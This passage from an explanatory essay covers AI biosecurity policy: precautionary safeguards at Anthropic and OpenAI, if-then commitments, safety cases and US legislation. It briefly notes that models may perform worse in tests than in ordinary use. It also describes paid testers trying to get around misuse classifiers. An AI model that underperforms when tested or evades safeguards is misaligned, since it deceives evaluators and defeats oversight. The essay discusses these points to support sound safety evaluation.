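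The strongest case for Bommasani's side is in a later article by a slightly different group, published in *Science* in July 2025. It argues that policy should follow the evidence and help produce it faster. A rule that targets the wrong step of an attack wastes money and political attention and leaves the real weakness in place. If obtaining materials is the hard part of a biological attack, for example, stricter checks by the companies that sell them would protect against attackers whether or not they use AI.

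In the worked example, such checks would reduce the full 0.2% risk rather than only the tenth of it due to AI. At the same cost and effectiveness, they would be worth $1 billion a year instead of $100 million. This is a strong argument for starting with general defences, though it is weaker if those defences are already good or if AI helps attackers get around them.

By 2025 the two sides agreed on a great deal. The *Science* article also calls for testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harm and legal protection for outside researchers, and it warns that calls for evidence have served as an excuse for inaction. The two sides still disagree about imposing bans and other firm restrictions while the evidence is incomplete. A high standard of evidence is more suitable for fraud, where victims soon complain and regulators can respond, than for an epidemic, where there might be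 no clear evidence until the disaster happens.

### Safeguards without proof

In 2025, two companies adopted precautions against biological misuse while saying they had no proof that the precautions were necessary. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried.

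Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe, so it required the stricter protections for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the danger threshold. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before it needed them. Separate AI systems read users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Other measures made it harder to steal the model's weights. The company admitted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions and would add moderately to its computing costs. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

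In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. That rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that there was no definitive evidence that this model could. The company reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over it. Comparing each model only with the one before could miss that combined effect.

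The test results for ChatGPT Agent were mixed. SecureBio found that it was better than o3 at tasks that required combining many sources. But it did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and other experts found errors that could set back even someone with some experience by months. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised ChatGPT Agent's rating in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers.

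Neither decision was alarmist, because both companies said what they didn't know. A headline announcing that the models could help novices make biological weapons would have been alarmist. The Active Site trial, which ran that summer with models of the same generation, doesn't show that the companies were wrong to act. They didn't have its results when they decided, and those results don't rule out that AI nearly doubled beginners' success rate.

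The two possible mistakes also had different consequences. Unnecessary safeguards would have annoyed some scientists and used some computing power, but the companies could remove them. If the companies had left out safeguards that were needed, an attacker might have kept what the model had taught them. This difference supports a temporary precaution but helps less in deciding how long to keep it. The companies' explanations were largely qualitative, so outsiders can't use them to calculate whether the benefits exceeded the burden on researchers.

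### If-then commitments

Both companies were following rules they had written in advance. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company could promise to offer its model only with a tested filter if the model raises beginners' success rate by ten percentage points in a trial. A sceptic who thinks this will never happen and a pessimist who expects it next year can both agree to the promise, because the company has to do little if the sceptic is right.

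Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define dangerous abilities and what the companies promise to do. There is little evidence so far about how well the frameworks work.

Such a promise can fail if its condition is vague, if nobody runs the test, if the safeguard isn't ready when the company needs it, or if the company rewrites the promise. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accuses the company of changing an earlier commitment around the release of Opus 4. One commenter asks whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it adopted the stricter protections without deciding that the model required them.

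A company sometimes has good reason to change a promise, because a threshold chosen in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But if the company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and can revise it at any time, the promise gives outsiders little protection. They would have more reason to trust it if the company had to announce changes before it knew the next model's results, and if someone else judged whether the model had reached the threshold.

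### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer more explicitly. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability case, an argument that a model can't give attackers serious help even without safeguards. The developer describes the possible attacks, identifies the abilities they require, tests the model for those abilities, and argues that a model that fails the tests would also fail to help a real attacker.

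Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how demanding this is. They examined part of an inability case about hacking, which had seven components that all had to be true. If the components are independent and we are 95% confident in each, our confidence that all seven are true is only 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To be 95% confident that all seven are true, we need about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers can reach that level when a component depends on a judgement about the future. Separate arguments for the same conclusion would help, because the case could still hold if one of them failed.

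A developer can be 95% confident that a model adds no risk of a large outbreak and still have enough doubt to justify a precaution. Suppose that if the developer is wrong, the model adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, the increase that forecasters associated with a strong trial result. The expected added risk is then 5% of 0.4 percentage points, or 0.02 percentage points, which is exactly the threshold for the $100 million package.

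An inability case can be wrong for several reasons. The testers may not get the most out of the model, and users may later do better with new tools or further training. The list of attacks may leave out one that works. A model may also perform worse in a test than in ordinary use, and Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish between the two. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to try to prove the argument wrong.

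If tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable and has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might do this. The company hires people to get around the safeguards and measures how long they take to obtain harmful answers. It then estimates how many novices would spend that much time, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much harm they would cause. Testing continues after release, and the company has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a limit it has set.

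This is closer to the real decision than a count of blocked requests, but it depends on assumptions about attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 and assume that the hired testers are on average more skilled at evading safeguards. Their argument therefore wouldn't cover the scientists at state institutions who covertly used Claude. It also requires the safeguards to stay in place, which nobody can guarantee for an open model.

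### Where the law puts the burden

American states have mostly chosen process regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The following year, California passed a transparency law, SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws require developers to supply evidence, but not to prove that a model is safe before they release it.

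Evidence supplied by a company is only useful if someone can check it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect how the rest of the country and other governments regulate AI. If officials collect companies' documents without checking them, the public will still depend on each company's account of its own models.

Some federal proposals from 2026 take a similar approach. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to both disclose and address catastrophic risks. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI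 models for three years. That could spare companies from following different rules in each state, but would make it harder to learn from states' experiments.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators working on a Senate draft want to go further. They want to give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and to let the government block unsafe models. The law's definition of "unsafe" would largely determine who had the burden of proof. A model with inconclusive test results could be released if officials had to show that it was dangerous, but not if the developer had to show that it was safe.
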